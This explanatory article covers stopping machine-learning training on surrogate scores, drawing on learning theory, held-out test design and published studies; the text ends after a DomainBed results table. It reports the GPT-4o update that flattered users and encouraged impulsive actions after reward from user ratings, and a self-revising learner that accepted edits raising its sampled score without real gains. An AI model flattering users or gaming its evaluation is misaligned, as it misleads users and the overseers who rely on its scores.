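# Stopping a learner on a surrogate test when the true objective cannot be measured

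## What it means to stop a learner on a surrogate test

To train a machine-learning system, a program repeatedly makes small adjustments to it and someone checks how it does, until a person or a rule ends the training. That decision usually comes before anyone can measure how well the system does its intended job, so it is based on another score that is available at the time.

Suppose a team is training an assistant to repair software faults. It has set aside 200 repair jobs that the assistant never trains on, and every few hours it runs the assistant on all of them. At the last four checks the assistant solved 58, 61, 63 and 64 percent. The team cares about whether customers' programs still work a month after a repair, but it won't have a figure for that before it must either pay for more training or stop.

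The assistant is a *learner*, meaning any system that changes with data or feedback, such as a neural network in training, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that reinforcement learning adjusts towards higher reward, or an agent that edits its own instructions. The *true objective*, written J, is whether customers' programs still work. J is the performance that matters in use, but at the time of the decision the team can measure it only rarely and at high cost, if at all. The *surrogate* is the share of the 200 jobs solved, a measurable score that the team uses in place of J. An *oracle* is a source that gives the true answer or score on request. The team could approximate one by paying engineers to follow up every repair for a month, and could perhaps afford to consult it twice.

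The 200 jobs form a *held-out set*, which is a set of examples or tasks that the team keeps out of training and uses to estimate performance on new ones. A new example can belong to a familiar task, such as a fresh fault in a program the assistant has practised on. An *unseen task* is one that the learner has not trained on at all, such as repairs in a programming language absent from its training. Each saved state of the assistant is a *checkpoint*, and the checkpoint with the highest J is the *true peak*. A *stopping rule* determines, from what the team has observed so far, whether to stop and which checkpoint to keep.

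One very common rule counts failures to improve. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, write it out formally. Let v(t) be the held-out score at check t, with higher being better, and let T be the *patience*, the number of checks without improvement that the rule tolerates. Training stops at the first t for which

v(t − T) ≥ max{ v(t − T + 1), …, v(t) },

or when the budget runs out. The team then keeps the checkpoint with the best score so far. A tie does not count as an improvement. Under this rule the repair team would train on, since its score has gone up at every check. Whether that is the right call depends on what the team wants to be able to claim when it does stop.

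### Four claims behind "we can stop"

The team may mean that no later checkpoint would have a higher J than the present one. To support this claim about checkpoints that do not exist yet, the team needs a surrogate that peaks at the same point in training as J, whatever the heights of the two curves. It also has to recognise the peak before seeing much of what lies beyond it.

A more modest claim is that this checkpoint is the best of the run. Every candidate has already been saved, so the surrogate only has to give its highest score to the checkpoint that is best under the true objective, J. Overestimating every checkpoint by twenty points would not change which one is selected.

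The patience rule uses one score both to end the run and to rank its checkpoints, but a score that ranks checkpoints well can still be a poor guide to when to stop. Apicella and colleagues tested this on 26 tabular datasets with small networks and on two image collections with a larger one. They trained every network for the full planned length, then worked out where a patience of 20 would have ended the run. They measured how far the kept checkpoint fell short, on a separate test set, of the best test score anywhere in the run. No held-out criterion was best in every case. When the criterion only ranked finished checkpoints, the metric used in the final test (accuracy, for instance) often did as well as the held-out loss, the error score that training minimises, or better. When the same metric also ended the run, it could do worse. A likely reason is that accuracy on a small held-out set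 changes in jumps, and the rule counts the flat stretches between them as a lack of improvement.

A decision to release a system usually depends on a different claim: that J is above some required level. A correct ranking can't establish this. The surrogate has to match J's level, or overstate it by no more than a known amount. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the held-out sets of two heavily used image benchmarks, following the original collection and labelling procedures as closely as they could, and tested a decade's worth of models on the new images. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models barely changed. The leading model fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, so the old set would have been a good guide for choosing a model but a bad one for deciding whether it met an 80 percent requirement.

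Even the ranking was unreliable among models with similar scores. The leading model came third on the new images, and the model that had been fourth, 0.4 points behind, came first. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run often differ by 0.4 points or less.

The strongest claim is that the learner is right on every input. An average over 200 jobs, or even 200,000, cannot establish this because it doesn't cover the other inputs. The surrogate would need either complete coverage, which means testing every possible input, or certified completion, which means proving from stated premises that the learner is now right on all of them.

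It is easy to infer one of these claims from another, but the inferences mostly fail. A learner can be past its true peak and still above the required level, or at its peak and useless. If the surrogate and J peak at the same time, the repair team's rising score is some evidence that more training still helps. It is not evidence that 64 percent on the held-out jobs is good enough for customers.

### Three sources of error

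Recht and colleagues split the difference between two test results into parts, and with a small change of reading the split serves for stopping decisions too. Let L be a learner's error rate. S is the held-out set and D is the distribution behind it, the hypothetical endless supply of examples of the same sort. S′ is a new test set and D′ is the distribution behind that one. Then

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

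This decomposition is trivial algebra, since the middle terms cancel, but it usefully separates errors that need different remedies. For the repair team, D′ represents the jobs that customers will bring, and the first two brackets sum to the error the team makes by trusting its own score.

The bracket on the right is the error due to chance, because a finite test set can contain easier or harder examples than its distribution does on average. With 10,000 images, Recht and colleagues put the 95 percent margin at no more than one point either way. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) applies the same decomposition to SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and gives an average margin of 0.6 points on a new set of Wikipedia questions. For the repair team, a score near 60 percent on 200 jobs has a margin of about seven points either way, which is more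 than the whole rise from 58 to 64. The jobs are the same at every check, so comparisons between checkpoints are probably steadier than that margin suggests. Chance error is most likely to misrank checkpoints that are nearly equal, and testing on more held-out jobs reduces it.

Testing on more jobs of the same kind does not reduce the middle bracket, which is a difference between test and use. The drop in ImageNet accuracy was far too large to be due to chance, and Recht and colleagues attribute it to slightly harder images. When they built a test set from only the easiest images in their candidate pool, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels. If such a difference is about the same for every checkpoint, it invalidates any claim about the level of performance but does not change the ranking of checkpoints or where performance peaks.

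A test can also differ from use by leaving out a behaviour that matters. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's model, that finished rolling out on April 25, 2025 and began to be withdrawn on April 28. OpenAI was deciding whether to release a trained model, not whether to continue training it, but it used the same sort of evidence. It treats its offline evaluations as "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users", and these generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the scores. The update turned out to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions, behaviour that none of the company's pre-release evaluations specifically tracked.

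The remaining source of error arises when training itself weakens the link between surrogate and objective. A team can cause this by repeatedly tuning its learner against the same held-out set, an effect Recht and colleagues call the "adaptivity gap". They found little sign of it on ImageNet. If years of tuning had inflated scores on the old test set, later models should have lost more accuracy on the new images, but each extra point of accuracy on the old set went with about 1.1 points on the new one.

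Training directly on the surrogate, or on something close to it, is the more worrying route. The GPT-4o update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward, and the user trial included similar ratings among its measures, so it partly measured something that training had just increased. OpenAI blames several changes acting together, so this is at most part of the explanation.

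The gap between the surrogate and the true objective grows during training, so the true objective can peak before the surrogate does. If the gap were constant, both would peak at the same time. Training past the true peak while the surrogate still rises is called *overoptimisation*.

### A toy model

A small calculation shows what a growing gap does to a stopping rule. It comes from an appendix to a paper on training language models to use tools over several turns, where Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, train the model on one selected step and worry that its behaviour at other steps will change as a side effect. They reduce the learner to a single number θ, which starts at 0 and which training pushes upward. The surrogate is

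Ĵ(θ) = 1 − exp(−θ),

and the true objective subtracts a penalty in proportion to θ:

J(θ) = 1 − exp(−θ) − cθ.

Training uses only Ĵ. The slope of Ĵ is exp(−θ), which shrinks but never reaches zero, so the surrogate has no peak. The slope of J is exp(−θ) − c. For c below 1, this slope is positive at first, reaches zero at θ = −ln c, and is negative from then on. J therefore peaks at θ = −ln c, where the surrogate and the penalty rise at the same rate.

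With c = 0.15, the true score peaks at θ = 1.897, which training reaches at about step 10. At that point the true score is 0.565 and the surrogate score is 0.847. By step 60 the surrogate score has risen to 0.969 and the true score has fallen to 0.449.

Chen and colleagues then ran a patience rule on this learner 400 times, with a patience of 4 and random noise of 0.02 in the evaluations. Given the true score, the rule stopped at step 9.2 on average, with a true score of 0.560. Given only the surrogate, it stopped at step 19.0, with a true score of 0.547.

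The surrogate stops the learner late, at nearly twice the right number of steps, but this moderate delay loses little true score because J is nearly flat around its peak. Stopping on the surrogate leaves the true score 0.018 below its peak, while training on to step 60 leaves it 0.116 below. The surrogate rule therefore avoids about 85 percent of the loss without measuring the true objective.

The surrogate rises forever, so the rule stops training only because the readings are noisy. Between steps 10 and 60 the surrogate gains about 0.0024 per step on average, a small fraction of the noise in a single reading, so eventually four readings in a row fail to beat an earlier reading that was high by chance. With exact readings, the rule would never stop training, and it would run to the end of its budget. In this model, a more precise held-out test would make the true outcome worse.

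How late the stop comes also depends on c, which has no effect on the surrogate. Chen and colleagues report that raising c from 0.08 to 0.45 moves the true peak from step 22 to step 2. The surrogate curve is the same in every case, so the patience rule still stops near step 19, where θ is about 2.44. The formulas then give these true scores:

| Penalty c | Step of true peak | True score at peak | True score near step 19 | True score at step 60 |
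|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 22 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 0.15 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.45 | 2 | 0.19 | −0.19 | −0.59 |

At c = 0.08, the stop is a little early but loses almost none of the true score. At c = 0.45, stopping is still better than training on, though the learner ends up with a score below the 0 it had before training. When the penalty is very small, training on is better. At c = 0.01, stopping gives 0.89, while training to step 60 would have given 0.93. Stopping late is better than not stopping once the true score has peaked, but a team cannot tell from the surrogate curve whether it has.

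Chen and colleagues describe the linear penalty as an assumption, chosen to show how the two curves diverge. They did not fit it to any measurement, so neither the 85 percent nor the ten-step delay is an estimate for a real system. They also report one real training run in which the score on an outside benchmark peaked at step 15 and the held-out score on the training domain peaked at step 35. Each benchmark score comes from a single evaluation, and repeated evaluations of the same model could differ by three to five points, so the twenty-step gap between the peaks is only approximate.

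## What a decision to stop can guarantee

In Chen and colleagues' toy model, the patience rule stopped only because of noise. But even with perfect measurements, a run of checks without improvement is weak evidence that a learner has finished. Learning theorists have studied the noiseless case since the 1960s, and they distinguish whether a learner ever reaches the right answer from whether anyone can tell at the time that it has.

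### Convergence without a signal

E. Mark Gold's *Language identification in the limit* (1967) models a child who learns a language only from correct sentences. A language in this model is a set of sentences, and the learner starts with a family of candidate languages that includes the true one. The learner sees sentences of the true language one at a time, in any order and with repetitions allowed, and eventually sees every one. After each sentence, the learner guesses which candidate is the true language.

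Let G(t) be the candidate the learner names after t sentences. The learner *identifies the language in the limit* if there is some n such that G(t) is the same correct candidate for every t ≥ n. It identifies the family in the limit if it does this for every language in the family, whatever order the sentences arrive in. The definition does not require anyone to know n. Bonato (2006) explains in *A Study on Learnability for Rigid Lambek Grammars* that nobody can know at any finite stage whether the learner has succeeded, because the next sentence may change its guess.

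Numbers can stand in for sentences. *Finite identification with positive and with complete data*, by de Jongh and Vargas Sandoval, gives the example of the family {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on. A simple learner guesses the set that runs from 0 up to the largest number it has seen. If the true set is {0, 1, 2} and the data begin 0, 2, 1, 0, 2, the guess is right from the second item onward. But the data could have begun the same way if the true set were {0, 1, 2, 3} and the 3 had not come up yet. Any finite stretch of data from the true set also fits a larger set in the family, so no run of unchanged guesses, however long, shows that the guess will not change again. A learner with a patience of T, which stops after T unchanged guesses, will stop on the wrong set if the 3 does not appear within T items of the last change.

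The last change of mind does happen at a definite point. Bonato describes a lemma that Blum and Blum proved in 1975: if a learner converges on every presentation of a language, some finite sequence of sentences from that language locks the guess, and no further sentence from it will change the guess. In the number example, a single 2 locks the guess {0, 1, 2}. The lock holds only if all further data come from {0, 1, 2}, so an observer would have to know the true set already to recognise it.

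Whether a learner can converge depends on the family of sets. If the family contains every finite set and also the set of all numbers, no learner can identify every member in the limit. Gold's argument, as Bonato outlines it, constructs a stream to defeat any given learner. The stream shows only 0 until the learner names {0}, then adds 1 until it names {0, 1}, then adds 2, and so on. A learner that can identify every finite set must therefore keep changing its guess, although the stream lists every number. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025), in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, show that a learner that makes two guesses at a time can handle some such families. Here it would always name the set of all numbers alongside its usual guess. From some point on, one of the two guesses is always right, but the learner can't tell which.

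A stream designed to mislead may seem too pessimistic for machine learning, where examples usually come at random. Random data do help. Charikar and colleagues report that if a learner can identify a family in the limit, then with independent random examples the probability of a wrong guess can fall exponentially. The smallest case shows why this still gives no stopping time. Suppose the only candidates are {0} and {0, 1}, and that under {0, 1} a share ε of the examples are 1s. A learner that names {0} until it meets a 1 is then still wrong after t examples with probability

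(1 − ε)^t.

This shrinks quickly if ε is one half and very slowly if ε is one in a million. To work out how long to wait, the learner needs a lower bound on ε, which a stream of zeros does not provide.

Ordinary software testing is one-sided in the same way. Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, places it in a class of problems where evidence eventually exposes wrong hypotheses but never confirms the right one. One failed test proves that a repair assistant's patch is faulty, but a patch can pass any number of tests and still contain a fault that none of them reached.

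### Data that only one candidate fits

Gold also considered a stricter standard, *finite identification*. The learner can wait any length of time before guessing, but it must stop after its first guess, and that guess must be correct.

A learner can stop with a guess that is guaranteed to be correct when each candidate has a *definite finite tell-tale*, a finite set of observations that fits that candidate and no other. Formally, a finite set D is a definite tell-tale for the language L if D ⊆ L and, for every language L′ in the family, D ⊆ L′ implies L′ = L. A learner with a list of tell-tales waits until every member of one of them has appeared and then names the matching language. It has to wait because, if the data also fitted a second candidate, the stream could continue as that candidate and make the guess wrong. The exact theorem is that an algorithm can finitely identify a family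 if and only if an algorithm can produce a definite tell-tale for each of its languages. De Jongh and Vargas Sandoval credit this theorem to Mukouchi and, at the same time, to Lange and Zeugmann.

The nested number sets have no such tell-tales, because anything in {0, 1, 2} is also in {0, 1, 2, 3}. Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025) give an even smaller example in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, with two possible worlds, where everything observable in the first is also observable in the second. A learner can identify the true world in the limit by believing in the first until it observes something possible only in the second. If the first world is the true one, that observation never comes, so the learner is right from the start but is never entitled to stop.

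This changes if the learner is told for each number whether it belongs to the set, instead of only being shown members. "2 is in, 3 is out" then fits only {0, 1, 2} in the family. De Jongh and Vargas Sandoval prove that with such complete data, learners can finitely identify every finite family of sets. Without the negative labels, they can do so only if no set in the family is a proper subset of another.

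*Inductive Inference with Bounded Mind Changes* (Mukouchi, 1992) studies a middle case, where we know in advance the most times the learner will change its guess. With the candidates {0} and {0, 1}, this limit is one. Once a 1 appears, the learner has used its only change and can stop with certainty. If no 1 appears, the learner cannot use the limit to decide when to stop.

This certainty depends on the true set being in the family. If the true set were {0, 2}, the labels "2 is in, 3 is out" would still lead the learner to announce {0, 1, 2}, which wrongly includes 1.

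### When the learner can do without its teacher

In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) applies the distinction to agents that revise themselves. The learner can query a *teacher*, an oracle that always returns the exact answer. Lu examines when the learner can stop querying and still be right on every future input, which is called certified completion.

Lu's positive result concerns a deliberately simple kind of task. A known rule φ turns each input x into a list of d bits, its features. The target is an unknown list of d bits, θ, which picks out some of the features, and the correct answer is 1 if an odd number of the selected features are 1:

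f(x) = θ · φ(x) (mod 2).

Feature lists can be added bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. The *span* of some lists is everything obtainable by adding them together in any combination. Let W be the span of the features of all possible inputs and V the span of the features of the inputs on which the learner has consulted the teacher. Lu proves that

- the replies so far determine the answer on x if and only if φ(x) lies in V;
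- they certify the answers on every input if and only if V = W.

To prove this, suppose first that φ(x) is a sum of queried feature lists. Then the answer on x is the sum of the teacher's replies to those queries, whatever θ is. If φ(x) instead lies outside V, then by linear algebra there is a list u with u · φ(x) = 1 and u · v = 0 for every v in V. The targets θ and θ + u therefore give the same answers to every query so far but opposite answers on x.

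Lu's worked example has d = 3. The features of a number are its last three binary digits, least significant first, so 1 becomes (1, 0, 0) and 6 becomes (0, 1, 1). Suppose the true target is (1, 1, 0) and the learner asks about 3, 5 and 6. It gets the replies 0, 1, 1. A different target, (0, 0, 1), would have produced the same replies:

| Input | Features | Answer under (1, 1, 0) | Answer under (0, 0, 1) |
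|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The inputs are all different, but the features of 6 are the sum of the features of 3 and 5, so the third question added no information beyond the first two. A learner that settled on (0, 0, 1) would have a perfect score on its three tests but be wrong on half of all numbers, because the two targets disagree whenever an odd number of the last three digits are 1.

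If the learner had asked about 1 instead of 6, the replies would still have been 0, 1 and 1, but they would have determined θ. The reply on 1 means the first bit of θ is 1. Given that, the reply on 3 means the second bit is 1, and the reply on 5 means the third bit is 0. These three queries certify the answer on every natural number because the features have only three independent directions and the queries cover them all.

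Lu turns this into a procedure. The learner may choose its own questions and rewrite the program that chooses them. Before each call to the teacher, a protected check tests whether the proposed input would add a new direction. If it would not, or if the proposing program takes too long, the procedure instead uses an input from a prepared list that covers W. Every call therefore adds a direction, and the learner finishes after at most r calls, where r is the dimension of W. No deterministic method can guarantee fewer, because there are 2^r different targets and q yes-or-no replies can separate at most 2^q of them.

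Rewriting the question-choosing program can speed up partial progress, but it does not affect the final guarantee. In one experiment, Lu changed which inputs were common halfway through and measured the average share of inputs with certified answers before completion. With d = 12, this share was 50 percent for a program that kept revising itself after the change, 9 percent for a frozen one, and 53 percent for a simple greedy method that needed far less computation. All three finished after exactly 12 calls with no errors. Before the change, the self-revising program had accepted edits that raised its score on a sample of inputs but did not change its true coverage.

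### What nobody can automate in general

The certificate requires somebody to know W already. In the three-digit example, W is obvious from the definition. But Lu proves that no algorithm can correctly determine the span from the code of every program that computes features, even if each program outputs only a single bit.

The argument uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program ever finishes. No algorithm can do this for all programs. For any program P, let the feature of the number n be 1 if P finishes within n steps and 0 otherwise. This feature can always be computed by running P for n steps. The span of the features has dimension 0 if P never finishes, because every feature is 0, and dimension 1 if P finishes, because some feature is 1. An algorithm that always found the dimension would therefore solve the halting problem.

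Giving the learner a short list of candidates instead of a feature rule does not avoid the difficulty. For a finite list, completion requires a *separating set*, a finite set of inputs such that any two candidates that agree on it agree everywhere. With a separating set and N candidates, Lu's learner needs at most N − 1 calls to the teacher, because each useful reply eliminates at least one candidate. But suppose the first candidate always answers 0, and the second answers 1 on input n if the program P finishes within n steps and 0 otherwise. If P finishes, a separating set must contain an input on which the two differ. Running P for the largest number of steps in the set would then reveal whether it ever finishes.

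The same construction shows that no program can calculate, for every learner, how long to wait. Consider a learner that guesses "P never finishes" and switches if P finishes. It changes its mind at most once and always converges to the truth, but Lu shows that no algorithm can compute, for every P, a time after which the guess is final. Svozil (2026), in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, connects this result with the Busy Beaver function, the longest running time of any program of a given length that eventually finishes. This function grows too fast for any algorithm to compute a waiting time that is always sufficient.

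These results concern a single method that must work for all programs. They do not rule out proofs in particular cases, just as the undecidability of the halting problem does not stop a programmer from proving that a certain loop ends after ten rounds. For the three-digit features, the proof that 1, 2 and 4 cover everything takes one line. If no two candidates in a list compute the same function, an algorithm can find a separating set by trying inputs until each pair disagrees, and the search always ends. If two candidates might compute the same function, the search for a disagreement between them may never end. The theorem excludes a guarantee for the entire class, but Lu notes that stopping after several unchanged scores may be reliable for a restricted family under extra assumptions.

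For most learners in practice, the assumptions behind a guarantee are a greater obstacle than the halting problem. Lu's guarantee requires that the target has the assumed form and that the teacher never errs. A single wrong reply can lead the learner to a wrong target, and counting directions will not reveal the error. The team with the repair assistant has no finite list of features that provably determines whether a repair will hold, so it can't certify completion and can only make a claim about how often the assistant fails.

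### A bound on the error rate

A team can make that weaker claim without knowing the learner's structure. Suppose the team freezes the learner and tests it on n inputs drawn independently from some distribution. If the true error rate on that distribution is R, the learner passes all n tests with probability (1 − R)^n. The same expression appeared in the {0} and {0, 1} example, where the rare event was a 1 instead of an error. The learner in that example had no lower limit on the rate of the rare event, but the team can choose one, say 2 percent, and make no claim about error rates below it.

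If R is above 0.02, a perfect result has a probability below 0.98^n. The team wants this to be at most 5 percent:

0.98^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3.

Claiming that a learner's error is at most 2 percent, at 95 percent confidence, takes 149 tests without a failure. In general, the number of tests n must satisfy n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε), where ε is the error limit and δ is the permitted risk of passing a learner whose error is above that limit. At the same confidence, a limit of 1 percent takes 299 tests and a limit of 0.1 percent takes 2,995, and no finite number of tests can bring the limit to zero.

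The 95 percent means that, of the learners worse than the limit, at most one in twenty would pass the test. The probability that a learner that has passed is good enough also depends on how many bad learners the team submits, so it may not be 95 percent.

A learner can meet the limit and still fail the test. A learner with a true error rate of 1 percent, half the limit, passes only about 22 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1 percent passes about 86 percent. A team can tolerate one failure only if it decides to before testing, and it then needs 236 test cases to support the same claim. The repair assistant, which solves 64 percent of its held-out jobs, would almost certainly fail a zero-failure test within its first ten jobs.

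The bound also applies only to what the tests measure. If the repair team counts a job as passed when the program's own tests succeed, 149 passes limit the rate of failure on those tests. To limit the rate at which repairs break within a month, the team would have to follow 149 repairs for a month, which requires the oracle. The bound is also limited to the distribution that the tests came from, so it doesn't rule out a drop like the one on Recht and colleagues' new images. An error that affects one input in a thousand will usually go undetected in 149 tests, and if customers later send mostly inputs of that kind, the learner will fail most of the time without contradicting the original claim.

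### Six stopping rules compared

Lu ran an experiment in which a learner can aim for either guarantee. The tasks have the same form as before, with d equal to 8, 12 or 16, and every list of d bits occurs as the features of some input. Most inputs come from H, a random subspace with d − 2 dimensions. The rest come from anywhere in the full space, and Lu calls their share the full-space mass. For each value of this mass, Lu ran 200 tasks at each d, 600 in all, with a target of at most 2 percent error. A learner that has not met its stopping criterion after 4d training labels keeps its teacher.

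Two of the rules stop after d or 2d labels. A third stops when the learner's predictions on 128 unlabelled inputs have stayed the same at two checks in a row. The statistical rule requires a batch of fresh labels without an error. Each batch contains 252 labels instead of 149 because the rule allows up to eight attempts and Lu divides the 5 percent risk among them. The "rank on a stream" rule stops once the inputs that happen to arrive cover all d directions, while the "supplied basis" rule queries the teacher on d inputs known to cover them.

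| Rule | Stopped, mass 0.1 | Stopped with error above 2%, mass 0.1 | Labels, mass 0.1 | Stopped, mass 0.01 | Stopped with error above 2%, mass 0.01 | Labels, mass 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d labels | 100% | 65.33% | 12 | 100% | 12.83% | 12 |
| 2d labels | 100% | 33.83% | 24 | 100% | 0% | 24 |
| Stable predictions | 99.83% | 32.17% | 27 | 100% | 0.67% | 24 |
| Statistical | 88.00% | 0% | 1,033 | 90.67% | 0% | 953 |
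| Rank on a stream | 76.00% | 0% | 29 | 4.83% | 0% | 47 |
| Supplied basis | 100% | 0% | 12 | 100% | 0% | 12 |

The pattern follows from the geometry of the task. A wrong target that fails somewhere in H errs on half of all inputs. A wrong target that is right throughout H errs on half of the full-space inputs, so its overall error is half the full-space mass, which is 5 percent when the mass is 0.1 and 0.5 percent when it is 0.01.

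At a mass of 0.1, the rule that waits for stable predictions stopped with excessive error in 193 of 600 trials. The average error suggests that nearly all of these learners predicted correctly on H and were wrong outside it. Their predictions had settled because no input with a new direction had arrived recently. At a mass of 0.01, the rule almost never stops with excessive error, but the learners are no closer to the exact target. The same mistake now adds only 0.5 percent error instead of 5 percent, which is within the limit. Because the learner can't observe the mass, good results at one value are weak evidence that the rule will work at another.

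At a mass of 0.01, the statistical rule stopped in 90.67 percent of trials and the rank rule in 4.83 percent. Both rules met their own standards in every trial where they stopped. For the statistical rule, that standard is an error of at most 2 percent on inputs like those it tested. The learners it stopped had an average error of 0.335 percent. Since each had an error of either 0 or 0.5 percent, about two thirds of them must have had the wrong target.

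The rank rule certifies that the answer is right on every input, which would have been false for those learners. It needs at least two inputs from outside H to certify an answer, but the cap allows between 32 and 64 training inputs, and on average fewer than one of them comes from the full space. In most trials the data did not determine the target, so it was correct not to certify an answer.

Whether a team should stop at a low average error rate or wait for a certificate depends on how much harm an error does. If a wrong repair on a rare kind of program only makes a customer ask again, an error rate of 0.5 percent is probably fine, and waiting for a certificate would waste the teacher's time. If it destroys the customer's records, the average error rate is a poor measure of the risk.

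A learner of Lu's kind can decide separately for each new input whether to answer it or send it to the teacher. It checks whether the input's features lie in the span of its queries, and if they do, the answer is already certified. By Lu's formula, a learner that has covered only H can certify 99.25 percent of inputs at a mass of 0.01 and 92.5 percent at a mass of 0.1. Neural networks have no comparable way to check which answers their training data determine.

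The supplied basis needed the fewest labels of any rule in the comparison and gave the strongest guarantee. It certified every target after d labels, 12 on average, whereas the statistical rule used about 950 to 1,030 for a weaker claim. Part of the difference is an artefact, since Lu's statistical rule never trains on the labels it uses for testing, and Lu does not present its label count as a minimum. The rest comes from knowing the structure of the task and being free to choose the inputs. The rank rule uses the same knowledge of the structure but has to take the inputs that arrive, and at a mass of 0.01 this kept it from finishing in 19 of 20 trials.

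## Choosing held-out examples and unseen tasks

Unlike Lu's learner, the repair team has no list of inputs known to cover its whole task. It can only sample repair jobs, so what it can conclude from a score depends on where the jobs come from and how the team picks them.

### Four sources of test items

The easiest source of held-out examples is the training data. Suppose the team has 5,000 past faults from 40 programs, sets aside 200 at random and trains on the rest. The score on those 200 estimates how often the assistant will repair a new fault in one of the 40 programs, if the test faults and future faults come from the same distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe such a test as a contract about average performance on future data from the training distribution. The estimate becomes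 unreliable if the programs change, or if near-copies of one fault appear in both the training and test sets.

The team has to hold out whole programs if it wants to claim anything about programs the assistant has never worked on. It might train on 30 of the 40 and test on the other ten. The programs, and not just the faults, must then come from one distribution. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) calls this a meta-distribution. The assumption fails if the 40 programs are all popular open-source projects and the customers' programs are not. It also fails if the held-out programs share much of their code with the training programs, because the assistant has then already trained on that code.

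The team could also test on tasks from a different source, such as one company's private code. A bad result would refute a claim that the assistant can repair anything. A good result would support a claim about that company's code, but to extend the claim to customers, the team must assume that customers' code differs from the training data in similar ways and by about as much. The company is only one example of how sources differ, however many jobs it supplies.

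A random sample of jobs that customers have sent comes closest to what the team cares about. The team then has to assume only that next month's jobs will be like last month's. This assumption can fail if customers send harder jobs once they trust the assistant, or if later customers differ from early ones. The score on these jobs is still a surrogate, so the team has to compare it separately with the measured true objective.

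### Why the number of tasks matters more than the number of items

For claims about new programs, 1,000 jobs can be weaker evidence than 200. Treat each program as a task, and suppose the team tests m jobs from each of T randomly chosen programs. Let σ_B² be the variance of the assistant's success rate between programs, and σ_W² the average variance of single results within a program. The variance of the overall score is

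Var(score) = σ_B² / T + σ_W² / (Tm).

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same formula for a model that answers each question several times. Here, programs correspond to questions and jobs to repeated answers. Adding programs shrinks both parts of the formula, while adding jobs per program shrinks only the within-task part.

Suppose the assistant solves 64 percent of jobs overall, and its success rate varies between programs with a standard deviation of 20 points. Then σ_B² is 0.04. A single pass-or-fail result has a total variance of 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.2304, which leaves 0.1904 for σ_W².

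| Test | Between-task part | Within-task part | 95 percent margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 jobs from 10 programs | 0.00400 | 0.00019 | 12.7 points |
| 200 jobs from 200 programs | 0.00020 | 0.00095 | 6.7 points |

If the team treated the 1,000 jobs as independent, it would report a margin of 3 points, less than a quarter of the right figure. Even unlimited jobs from the same ten programs would only reduce the margin to 12.4 points. If the team has to estimate the variation between programs from those ten, the margin grows to nearly 15 points.

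The larger test is more precise if programs hardly differ. With these numbers, the two tests are equally precise when the standard deviation between programs is a little under 10 points. The larger test, with its 1,000 jobs, is also better for a claim about only those ten programs. Differences between programs then add no error, because the claim doesn't extend to other programs, and the margin of error is 2.7 points.

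Grouping matters in real benchmarks too. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large. For a claim about new passages, the 9,622 questions are therefore only as informative as about 1,000 independent ones.

New programs usually cost more to prepare than new jobs. If a program costs c_T to set up and each job costs c_J, the formula gives the lowest variance for a fixed budget at

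m = √( (c_T / c_J) × (σ_W² / σ_B²) ).

If setting up a program costs as much as ten jobs, the best choice in this example is about seven jobs per program.

Comparing two checkpoints takes less data, because the team can run both on the same jobs and measure the difference on each. Any difficulty the two checkpoints share then cancels out. The between-task part is now the variance of the *improvement* across programs, which is small if training helps all programs about equally. Small improvements are still hard to detect. In Miller's example, where the difference on each question has a variance of 1/9, detecting a three-point improvement four times out of five takes 969 independent questions. With 200 questions, the improvement would have to be about 6.6 points, slightly more than the repair team's entire rise from 58 to 64 percent.

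### Choosing a checkpoint for an unseen domain

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for training image classifiers to work in a new *domain*, where the labels are the same but the conditions differ, such as cartoons after training on photographs. Some did not report how they had chosen settings such as the learning rate. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a testbed, DomainBed, to compare nine methods on seven image collections. They held out one domain at a time, trained 45,900 networks, and chose among them in three ways.

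"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compares three ways to choose a network for a domain hidden during training. The first scores networks on held-out images from the training domains, which assumes that the hidden domain resembles them. The second leaves out each training domain in turn, tests on it and averages the results, which assumes that all domains come from one meta-distribution. The third scores networks on held-out images from the hidden domain itself. This is an oracle that a real user would not have, so the paper limits each method to 20 queries and does not allow the oracle to be used to choose when to stop training.

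The table compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method for finding features whose relation to the label is the same in every domain. Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which the relation between image and label differs between domains.

| Networks chosen on | Ordinary, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | Ordinary, all seven | IRM, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
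| Training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Hidden domain (oracle) | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

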